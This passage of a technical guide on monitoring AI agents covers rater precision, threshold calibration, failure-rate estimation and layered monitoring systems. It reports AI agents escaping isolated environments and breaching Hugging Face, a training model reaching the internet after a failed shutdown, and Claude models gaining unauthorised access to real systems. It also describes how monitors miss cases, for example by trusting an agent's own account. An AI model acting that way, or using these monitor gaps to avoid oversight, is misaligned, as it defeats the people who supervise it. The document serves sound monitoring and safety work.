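In a chain, a second rater scores only the responses that the first one flagged, which here are about 1% of the traffic. Suppose the second rater also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the first. It flags 81 of the 90 unsafe responses passed to it and about 100 of the 9,999 safe ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45% (81 / 181), while recall falls from 90% to 81%.

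Raters' errors are seldom independent, as tests of rater panels by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues showed. If both raters react to the word "delete", for example, the second will confirm many of the first's false alarms. Suppose it confirms 30% of them instead of 1%, which leaves about 3,000 false alarms. Shared errors can also preserve recall. If the second rater misses only the same 10 unsafe responses as the first, it confirms the other 90. Precision is then 90 / 3,090, or 2.9%.

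| Arrangement | Flags a day | Precision | Recall | Review time at 3 minutes per flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One rater, 1% false alarms | 10,089 | 0.9% | 90% | 504 hours |
| One rater, 0.1% false alarms | 1,090 | 8.3% | 90% | 55 hours |
| Two raters, independent errors | 181 | 45% | 81% | 9 hours |
| Two raters, shared errors | 3,090 | 2.9% | 90% | 155 hours |

An operator who cares more about recall can flag a response if either rater flags it. If the raters' errors are independent, recall rises to 99%, but the two raters together raise about 19,900 false alarms a day, and both have to score all the traffic.

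### Checks on every step

False alarms multiply when a rater checks each step of a trace, as they did when the highest step score decided the flag. With 40 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check, the share of sound traces that the rater flags at least once is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 0.18

If all the office assistant's traces had 40 steps, the rater would flag about 182,000 sound traces a day. Keeping the false-alarm rate for whole traces at 1% would require a rate of only about one false alarm per 4,000 checks.

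Checks on the same trace usually make some of the same mistakes, so the true share of sound traces flagged is probably below 18%. If all 40 checks always triggered together, for example on an unusual word, the rater would flag only 0.5% of sound traces. The operator can't calculate the rate for whole traces from the rate for single steps and has to measure it directly.

### Setting a threshold by conformal risk control

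Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target. Schirmer and colleagues used it to set the threshold of their step-by-step monitor. The monitor flags a response when a safety score falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold results in more flagged responses.

The operator collects *n* responses that are known to be safe and runs the rater on them. The right threshold is the highest one that satisfies this condition:

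*n* / (*n* + 1) × share flagged + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

If the threshold flags *k* of the *n* safe responses, the condition simplifies to (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target. With 200 safe responses and a target of 5%, (*k* + 1) / 201 must be at most 0.05, so *k* can be at most 9. To find the threshold, the operator takes the lowest safety score from each response and sorts these 200 scores. The tenth lowest is the threshold, because nine responses have a score below it.

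The added 1 stands for the next safe response. If that response comes from the same kind of traffic as the other 200, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags the response only if that score takes one of the first ten places, so the probability of a flag is 10 / 201, or just under 5%. Allowing *k* = 10 would raise this to 11 / 201, or 5.5%.

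A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 safe responses, because with fewer, 1 / (*n* + 1) is above the target. With exactly 999, the threshold must not flag any of them.

The false-alarm rate stays within the target on average over many possible calibration sets, but it can exceed the target with any single set. With 200 examples and *k* = 9, there is a 45% chance that the true rate is above 5%, and it could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which requires an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate to stay below the target. With an exact binomial limit at 95% confidence, which is slightly less strict than the paper's limit, the threshold could flag only 4 of the 200 responses. Under the same limit, a target of 0.1% would need about 3,000 safe responses with no flags.

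Like the methods for recalibrating scores, both versions assume that future traffic resembles the labelled examples. Suppose the office assistant gains law firms as customers, and responses to them make up 10% of the safe traffic. If the monitor flags 20% of these responses and 5% of the others, it flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% of safe traffic overall, and the formula does not detect the change. The operator therefore needs new calibration examples when the customers, the monitored model or the rater changes.

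An operator can use the same method to limit the share of unsafe responses that the monitor misses. The calibration set then consists of unsafe responses, and a 5% limit requires at least 19 of them. A random sample of the office assistant's traffic would need about 190,000 responses to include 19 unsafe ones. The operator also loses control over the rate of false alarms, which can become very high when the limit on misses is low.

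### Results on mathematics and harmful dialogue

In the mathematics test, two language models worked through problems step by step while a process reward model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. Both versions of conformal risk control kept false alarms within the target. Schirmer and colleagues compared them with two forms of e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate statistical model for each step. One form of e-valuator exceeded false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

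The e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions than the single threshold did, but much later. The single threshold was also faster on harmful text. An operator who wants to stop an agent before it acts may prefer the single threshold for its earlier alarms, while one who reviews finished answers may prefer the e-valuators because they catch more faults.

On harmful text, recall depended heavily on the rater. One dataset came with a rater trained to judge unfinished text, and with it the monitors caught nearly all the harmful responses. Recall stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, where the rater was Llama Guard, which isn't trained to judge unfinished text. On the mathematics problems, the process reward model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions at a target of 30%, while a rater that needs less compute, based on the writing model's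 own token probabilities, caught about half. Conformal risk control can limit a poor rater's false alarms but doesn't improve its ability to detect faults.

The comparison with token probabilities used target false-alarm rates from 5% to 50%. Even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day for the office assistant, so these results don't show how many unsafe responses a monitor would catch at a practical threshold.

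### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain of raters that the company uses on its own agents. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deception or unauthorised access. NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI explain the four automated layers:

| Layer | Rater | Evidence |
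|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A language model | Recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use |
| 2 | An investigative agent | The agent's full history, plus code run in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation of sensitive work | Network logs, system records and past incidents as well |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms, and relies on later layers to remove them. Layer 3 is probably the best protection against shared errors, because network logs don't depend on what the agent wrote about its own actions. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to layer 1.

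OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the office assistant's service, such a check would cover about 49,500 of the 989,911 unflagged responses a day. Ten of the unflagged responses are unsafe, so the sample would include one about every other day. A second rater with a 1% false-alarm rate would also raise about 495 false alarms a day on this sample, five times as many as on the responses that the first rater flagged. The check therefore adds little protection by itself, but its results can be used to estimate how much the first layer misses.

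The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. According to Diario TI, false alarms are too frequent to page people around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts are limited to working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

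To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes an alert that early would have given its responders time to intervene.

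The replay is useful evidence that the new system can detect an attack of this kind, but OpenAI ran it on a case it already knew, and nobody has published an independent check. One case can't establish recall or a false-alarm rate, and OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. Stopping the agents would also have required a timely response to the warning. The incident began in an evaluation, and on a literal reading of the current paging rules, an alert from an evaluation on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning. Unless the system paused the work automatically, the agents could keep running for about 60 hours, twice the margin in the replay.

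A real incident in September showed a similar gap between detecting a problem and stopping it. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the flag. Operators should therefore record both the detection delay and the time the activity stopped.

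OpenAI also found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. Sol's advantage came partly from the instructions, which OpenAI had optimised for it, so the comparison doesn't measure model quality alone.

During training, a flag doesn't change the model's reward, and OpenAI keeps the flagged example in the training data. It does this because a model that loses reward when its trace reveals misconduct may learn to hide it. Flags could then become rarer while the misconduct continued, which would make the monitor's figures misleading.

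### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's system checks for problems as they arise, whereas Anthropic searched stored records for incidents it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

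The automated search that selected these transcripts left out a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August and found a fourth incident, from January, among the omitted transcripts. A better rater would not have caught it, because its transcript was never selected for scoring.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, in two stages. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

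The four incidents comprised seven test runs. If each run has one transcript, only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that reached the second stage belonged to an incident. A rater with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 9,200 transcripts for people to read. Each run also lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person could hardly check one in a few minutes.

The search makes it less likely that there were other incidents of this kind, but finding the four known cases again is weak evidence of high recall. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the chance is higher if the people who designed the search knew the cases. The first stage also limits the finding of "no others", because a model that destroyed files without using the internet might leave none of the signs that this stage looked for.

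Tests of Anthropic's newer monitors on the first three incidents show an example of shared errors. The live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, but the monitors that read stored traces would have missed one incident because they accepted the agent's written claim that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed copies of the same model each tool result from that incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a second rater would repeat fewer of the first one's mistakes if it saw only the tool results, without the agent's account of them.

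### What a flag does not establish

OpenAI also uses a version of its monitoring on some customers' agents, but does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, so the customer has to interpret each flagged case. According to the service's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that the agent's actions need review. It does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent went against its instructions.

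An agent may still be running after the monitor flags it. The monitor works alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before it is flagged. Each alert includes a "request_paused" field. A value of true means that the system has registered a block, but it does not confirm that the work stopped or that anyone reversed earlier actions.

An alert also contains little evidence. It may include no reason, or only the name of a category. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own records of requests and tool calls, then compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Alerts are not a complete history of what happened, so the number of alerts is not a reliable count of incidents.

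### Workload and alarm fatigue

At three minutes per flag, the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate creates 504 hours of review a day, which would take 63 people working eight hours each. Three minutes is probably too short for a case like the dental response, where a reviewer would have to look up the law.

One reviewer could read 160 flags a day. If these were chosen at random from the 10,089, they would contain about 1.4 unsafe responses. The monitor would still have a recall of 90%, but the monitor and reviewer together would find only 1.4% of the unsafe responses. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would raise that percentage if the scores discriminate well.

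Some operators might instead adjust the threshold so that the monitor always produces 160 flags. This keeps the workload steady, but the number of flags then provides no information about risk, because it would stay at 160 even if the number of unsafe responses doubled.

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or ignore the alarms. This is called alarm fatigue, and low precision encourages it. In the first example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time. But if reviewers dismiss a fifth of the unsafe responses that are flagged, overall recall falls from 90% to 72%, even if they have time to look at every flag.

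An operator can measure reviewer fatigue by planting test cases in the queue and comparing how many reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. Faster decisions are a less clear sign of fatigue, because reviewers also speed up with experience.

### Deference to scores

Reviewers can also trust a score too much, which distorts the dashboard's figures if their verdicts serve as reference labels.

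Suppose reviewers receive 1,090 flagged responses, of which 90 are unsafe. If they check every response carefully, they confirm all 90 and wrongly confirm 2% of the 1,000 safe ones, which gives 110 confirmed cases. If they instead confirm a fifth of the responses without checking, they wrongly confirm 200 + 0.02 × 800 = 216 safe ones. The dashboard then shows 306 confirmed cases, more than three times the true number, and the monitor's precision appears to be 28% instead of 8.3%.

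Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict reduces the score's influence on that verdict, as it does when testers validate a rater. The software can still use the score to order the queue, but reviewers may guess that the first cases have high scores. Mixing in some unflagged responses helps with this.

Reviewers can also defer to a trace. Based on the models' traces, Anthropic wrote in its July report that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements, and explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Reviewers with a few minutes per flag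 are under much greater time pressure.

### The Epic sepsis score

Hospitals have used automated risk scores for years, so there is more evidence about their alerts than about alerts for AI agents. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

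*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (University of Michigan, 2021) independently tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63.

Later tests found similar problems elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Results varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

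One possible cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order may be correct but give the doctor no new information. An AI monitor could have the same weakness if it raised an alert because an agent admitted an error after the user had already complained.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different type of model, which is trained on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a recall of 60%:

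| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Precision per visit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first in all four systems. At the same recall, the first version had a precision of 7% to 14%. In the table, the score that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold from one hospital may not suit another. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate, but lower precision than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

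Precision also depends on what the tester counts. The software calculated a new score every 15 minutes, and half of the patients in Michigan had at least 93 scores. The table counts each visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. In Michigan, staff would have had to evaluate 69 such scores to find one case of sepsis. An operator who scores every step of an agent's run should report whether precision was calculated per step or per run.

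The study's 60% recall also leaves out patients who developed sepsis during the first hour, when the software showed no score unless a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

The alerts may still be useful despite their low precision. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the sepsis, depending on the health system. But the study measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the alerts led to earlier treatment or saved lives.

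Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients and limit repeated alerts. A hospital could, for example, silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. An operator of AI agents could similarly combine all flags from one run into a single case. This would reduce the workload but could hide a second, more serious problem in the same run. The software should therefore still send a new alert if the risk score rises sharply or a different kind of fault appears.

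## Estimating failure rates from scores

An operator's software can turn scores into a charted rate either by dividing the number of flagged responses by the number of scored responses or by averaging the risk scores.

The first method gives the flagged share, which is not a failure rate. In the first example, the flagged share is 1.0089%, about a hundred times the true failure rate. It also barely changes when the service becomes less safe. If the number of unsafe responses doubled from 100 to 200, the monitor would raise only about 89 more flags, and the daily total typically varies by about 100 by chance. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the monitor would raise about 1,000 more flags even though the responses were as safe as before.

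Averaging the scores gives the right rate only if they are calibrated on current traffic. The 1,000 responses in the earlier calibration table had an average risk score of 14.5%, but only 7.6% were faulty. After recalibration, the average score was also 7.6%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, prove a version of this rule for scores that estimate whether a classifier's verdict is correct.

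### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a tester has measured the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, the operator can correct the flagged share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so it is the share of sound responses that the monitor does not flag. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version that is easier to follow:

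estimated failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The formula first subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of responses flagged, because the two would be equal if every response were sound. It then divides the result by the probability that a faulty response is flagged minus the false-alarm rate.

In the first example, the result is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 0.01%. The table shows what happens if the tester's measurements are slightly off:

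| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed recall | Estimated failure rate | Unsafe responses a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00% | 90% | 0.0100% | 100 |
| 1.01% | 90% | −0.0012% | −12 |
| 0.99% | 90% | 0.0212% | 212 |
| 1.00% | 80% | 0.0113% | 113 |

An error of 10 percentage points in recall changes the estimated failure rate only a little, but an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate makes the estimate negative or doubles it. To measure the false-alarm rate even that precisely, a tester would need about 3.8 million labelled safe responses.

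The correction is much more useful for common faults. Suppose 10% of responses contain an unsupported claim, and a rater finds them with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The rater flags 12.5% of responses, and the formula corrects this to 10%. If the tester mistakenly used a false-alarm rate of 6%, the estimate would be 8.8%.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a rater to check whether recommended products and films were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were below zero, because the specificity was based on only three labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its rater wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of review comments, so any flagged share below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero. With only 94 pairs, the true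 false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so an estimate of zero does not rule out real matches.

The correction also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in live traffic as in the test. If the tester measured a recall of 95% on planted cases that were easier than real ones, the estimate for unsupported claims would be 8.3% instead of 10%.

No correction can help if the monitor never flags anything, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, but human reviewers found 23 defects. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and was not connected to the rater that judged quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that rater noted a suspected bug in 125, but none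 of these notes led to a failed check.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many automated scores with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), although *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the same idea to survey statistics in the 1970s. The operator first has people label a random sample of responses that the rater has also scored. For a rater that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the formula is:

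estimated failure rate = flagged share of all traffic + (faulty share of the sample − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose the rater for unsupported claims flags 12.5% of all traffic. In a random sample of 1,000 responses, it flags 12.1% and people find that 9.8% are faulty. The estimated failure rate is 12.5% + (9.8% − 12.1%) = 10.2%. This is higher than the 9.8% from human labels alone because the sample happened to have a smaller share of flagged responses than the full traffic, and so probably a smaller share of faulty ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for human labels alone.

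PPI doesn't require the rater to be accurate, because the human labels correct its average error, but the labeled sample must be drawn at random from the same traffic. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more flexible, since a tester can measure recall on planted cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI gives a more precise estimate when both methods use the same random sample.

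A poor rater can still make basic PPI less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the automated scores a weight, λ:

estimated failure rate = faulty share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the rater, and a weight of 1 gives the basic formula. The best weight for the unsupported claims is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 10.0% with a margin of about 1.4 points. For the unsafe responses in the first example, the best weight is only about 0.009, and basic PPI would need roughly 100 times as many human labels as a method that ignored the rater.

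The share of human labels that PPI saves is about the square of the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the human labels, if PPI uses the best weight and there are far more scores than labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) recommend choosing raters by this saving instead of by agreement with people, and test the approach on comparisons of machine translation systems. A rater whose scores consistently run opposite to the human labels can still save labels, because the formula then uses a negative weight.

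Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate the saving from the base rate, recall and specificity. The table applies their formula to both examples, for an estimate with a 95% margin of a tenth of the true rate:

| | Unsupported claims | Unsafe responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
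| Human labels without a rater | 3,460 | 3.84 million |
| Human labels with PPI | 1,860 | 3.81 million |
| Saving | 46% | 0.8% |

The saving for unsafe responses is tiny because the monitor has low precision. Iyanda and Arief (2026) prove in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* that for rare events the saving approaches recall × precision, so it disappears as the event gets rarer if the false-alarm rate stays the same. They studied power failures, but the mathematics also applies here. The earlier chain of two raters with independent errors, which had 81% recall and 45% precision, would save about 36%, but the operator would still need about 2.4 million labels.

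### Estimating what the monitor missed

An operator looking for rare faults should oversample the flagged responses, as when validating a rater, for instance by reviewing all of them and a random sample of the rest. In the first example, the operator would review about 60,000 responses, made up of every flagged response and 5% of the others. The estimated number of unsafe responses would typically be off by about 14. A random sample of 60,000 from all traffic would contain only about six unsafe responses, and the estimate would typically be off by about 40.

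Suppose reviewers confirm 90 unsafe responses among the flags and find four more in the 5% sample of unflagged responses (OpenAI uses the same share for its own check). Each sampled response represents 20 unflagged ones, so the monitor missed about 4 × 20 = 80 unsafe responses. Its estimated recall is then 90 / (90 + 80), or 53%, compared with the 90% that the tester measured. If the monitor had missed only ten, as in the first example, a 5% sample would include four or more of them on only about one day in 1,000.

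The estimate is imprecise because it is based on four cases. The number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 205, which corresponds to a recall between 80% and 31%. Combining samples from several weeks would narrow this range, provided the monitor and the traffic did not change much in that time.

This calculation also assumes that the reviewers find every fault in the sample. If they find only 80%, the four cases represent about 100 misses, and the monitor's recall is 47%. An operator can estimate how much reviewers miss by having two people check the same responses independently. Zhang and colleagues did this with 80 conversations. One reviewer marked 15 as defective, and the other marked nine, including eight of the same ones. The second reviewer therefore found only 53% of those the first had marked. The reviewers' true detection rate may be lower still, because both can overlook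 the same subtle defects.

### When a sample contains no faults

If a random sample of *n* responses contains no faults, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but by the rule of three it is below about 3 / *n* with 95% confidence. This limit comes from the probability that a sample contains no faults, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a failure rate of *p* and falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*.

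A sample of 2,000 responses with no faults is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,500 unsafe responses a day in the office assistant's service. At the true rate of 0.01%, 82% of such samples would contain no faults. An operator who checked 2,000 responses a week would report no faults in most weeks, although the agent gave about 700 unsafe responses a week.

Showing that the rate is below 0.02% takes 15,000 responses without a fault. If the true rate is 0.01%, a sample of that size has only a 22% chance of being clean, so the operator will usually find at least one fault and have to calculate the limit from the number found. If reviewers notice only half of all faults, the limit for 2,000 clean responses doubles to 0.3%.

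The same rule applies to recall. The automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied caught none of 23 known defects, so its recall on defects like these could be as high as 3 / 23, or 13%.

### OpenAI's test of public conversations

People outside an AI company usually can't sample its traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to each. A rater based on GPT-5 Thinking checked these responses for 19 kinds of problem. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the resulting problem rates with estimates from about 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations per model.

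The two sets of rates differed by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. This is fairly accurate given that the public conversations were two to three years old and some problems were thousands of times as common as others, but it is still a wide range for a single rare problem. If the true rate is 0.01%, a service with 1,000,000 responses a day has 100 cases a day, and an estimate within a factor of 11 could be anywhere from about 9 to 1,100.

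Six of the 19 problems were closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was finished. For these, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. An estimate from WildChat would therefore be of little use for the office assistant. When the rater could not see the reasoning traces, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled.

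Rates from public and private conversations can also agree because the same rater errors affect both. If a rater wrongly flags 1% of sound responses in each set, both rates will be too high by about the same amount. The comparison therefore tests the choice of conversations more than the rater.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

A failure rate can rise even if the agent gets no worse at any task. Suppose long tasks fail 1% of the time and short tasks 0.1%, counting failures of every kind. If long tasks make up 10% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%. If their share rises to 30%, the overall rate almost doubles to 0.37%.

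A rise in the share of long tasks can even hide an improvement. If a new version of the agent reduces both failure rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 0.08%, but long tasks rise to 30% of traffic, the overall rate still increases from 0.19% to about 0.30%.

An operator can detect this by charting long and short tasks separately, or by calculating the overall rate as if the mix had not changed. With the old mix, the new version's rate is 0.1 × 0.8% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.152%, which shows the improvement. The adjusted rate only helps to find the cause. The unadjusted rate is still important because customers experience more failures, whatever the reason.

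Differences in language, customer or tool can have the same effect as differences in task length, and the operator can adjust only for those that the log records.

### Changes in the rater or the model

Updating a rater can suddenly change the measured rate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how the examples in a rater's prompt affect its decisions to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. Using mostly accepted answers as examples raised the measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points, even though the answers being rated were the same. Using mostly rejected answers did not lower it in the same way. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four different selections of examples.

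Overlap scoring separates the effect of a rater update from real changes in the responses. For a week or two, the operator runs both versions of the rater on the same responses. If the old version flags 1.0% of them and the new one flags 1.5%, the 0.5-point jump comes from the rater. The operator can mark the jump on the chart, or use the new version to rescore stored responses from earlier months.

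Overlap scoring is especially important if the monitored model changes at the same time. Suppose the operator scores stored responses from both models with both raters:

| Share flagged | Old rater | New rater |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| New model | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Each rater flags fewer responses from the new model than from the old one, but the chart would show a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, making the new model look worse.

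Even this comparison can be wrong if the raters have different error rates on the two models. The fall from 1.0% to 0.8% could mean that the old rater misses more of the new model's faults. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind. One rater, Mistral Large, judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly. Its recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where random guessing would give 0.

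Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies measurement errors. When Fiedler used the same recall and specificity to correct both models' results, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. In simulations, this shared correction was sometimes less accurate than no correction at all. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model was more stable. An operator who upgrades the office assistant's model should therefore label a sample of the new model's responses before reporting that the failure rate has fallen.

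### Drift detectors

Human labels arrive slowly, so some operators also use a drift detector, software that detects changes in the traffic or the scores without labels. A simple one compares recent scores with scores from a reference period. If 80% of scores were below 0.2 last month and only 74% are this week, the gap at 0.2 is 0.06. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest such gap at any score, and the detector raises an alarm when this statistic exceeds a limit.

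Sandoval and Topcu compared this method with their own detector, which reads the internal activity of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and estimates how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong. The detector raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. In each run, the researchers started with ordinary traffic and gradually mixed in a type of harmful content that the detector had not seen in training, until it made up 30% of the traffic. They did this ten times for each of ten types of content, and also tested the detectors on 90 streams without any added content:

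| Detector | Changes detected | Median share of new content at the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sandoval and Topcu's detector | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS statistic | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The simpler method was only slightly slower and raised no false alarms, so many operators may prefer it. A third method, which counts low-confidence verdicts, raised a false alarm on all 90 unchanged streams. Such verdicts made up 6.1% of the data used to set it up and 7.3% of the later traffic, and this small difference was enough to trigger it.

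These results are for large changes. In the office assistant's service, 11.5% of traffic is 115,000 responses a day, whereas doubling the unsafe responses would add only 100, which neither method is likely to detect. Sandoval and Topcu's detector would also raise about eight false alarms a day unless the operator made it less sensitive. It raised 14 in 90 streams, each with 19,000 responses after the initial period, and the office assistant produces that many responses in 27 minutes. The researchers also created the changes artificially, one type of content at a time, so it is unclear how well either method would work on natural changes.

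Resetting the reference period can make a detector less sensitive to later changes. In five longer tests, Sandoval and Topcu added each new type of content to the reference traffic once the system had adapted to it. In two of them, the detector raised no alarm for the fourth or fifth type.

An alarm shows that the traffic or the scores have changed, but not whether failures have become more common. If law firms start using the office assistant, a detector may raise an alarm even though the agent handles their requests well. To find out, the operator has to label a fresh sample. Sandoval and Topcu labelled up to 1,200 responses after each alarm to update their system, plus 300 to test it. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated system's recall and false-alarm rate were no more than five percentage points worse than before the change. Their labels came from another language model, so an operator who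 relies on human reviewers would pay considerably more for the same check.

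## What a dashboard can and cannot show about safety

A dashboard's figures describe only the responses raters have scored, but managers, customers and regulators can easily read them as measures of the whole system's safety. Suppose the office assistant's dashboard shows "0 critical incidents" for September. An unsafe response counts as an incident only if the operator scores it, the raters have a category for its fault, the monitor flags it and a reviewer confirms the flag. A zero can therefore mean either that nothing went wrong or that one of these steps failed.

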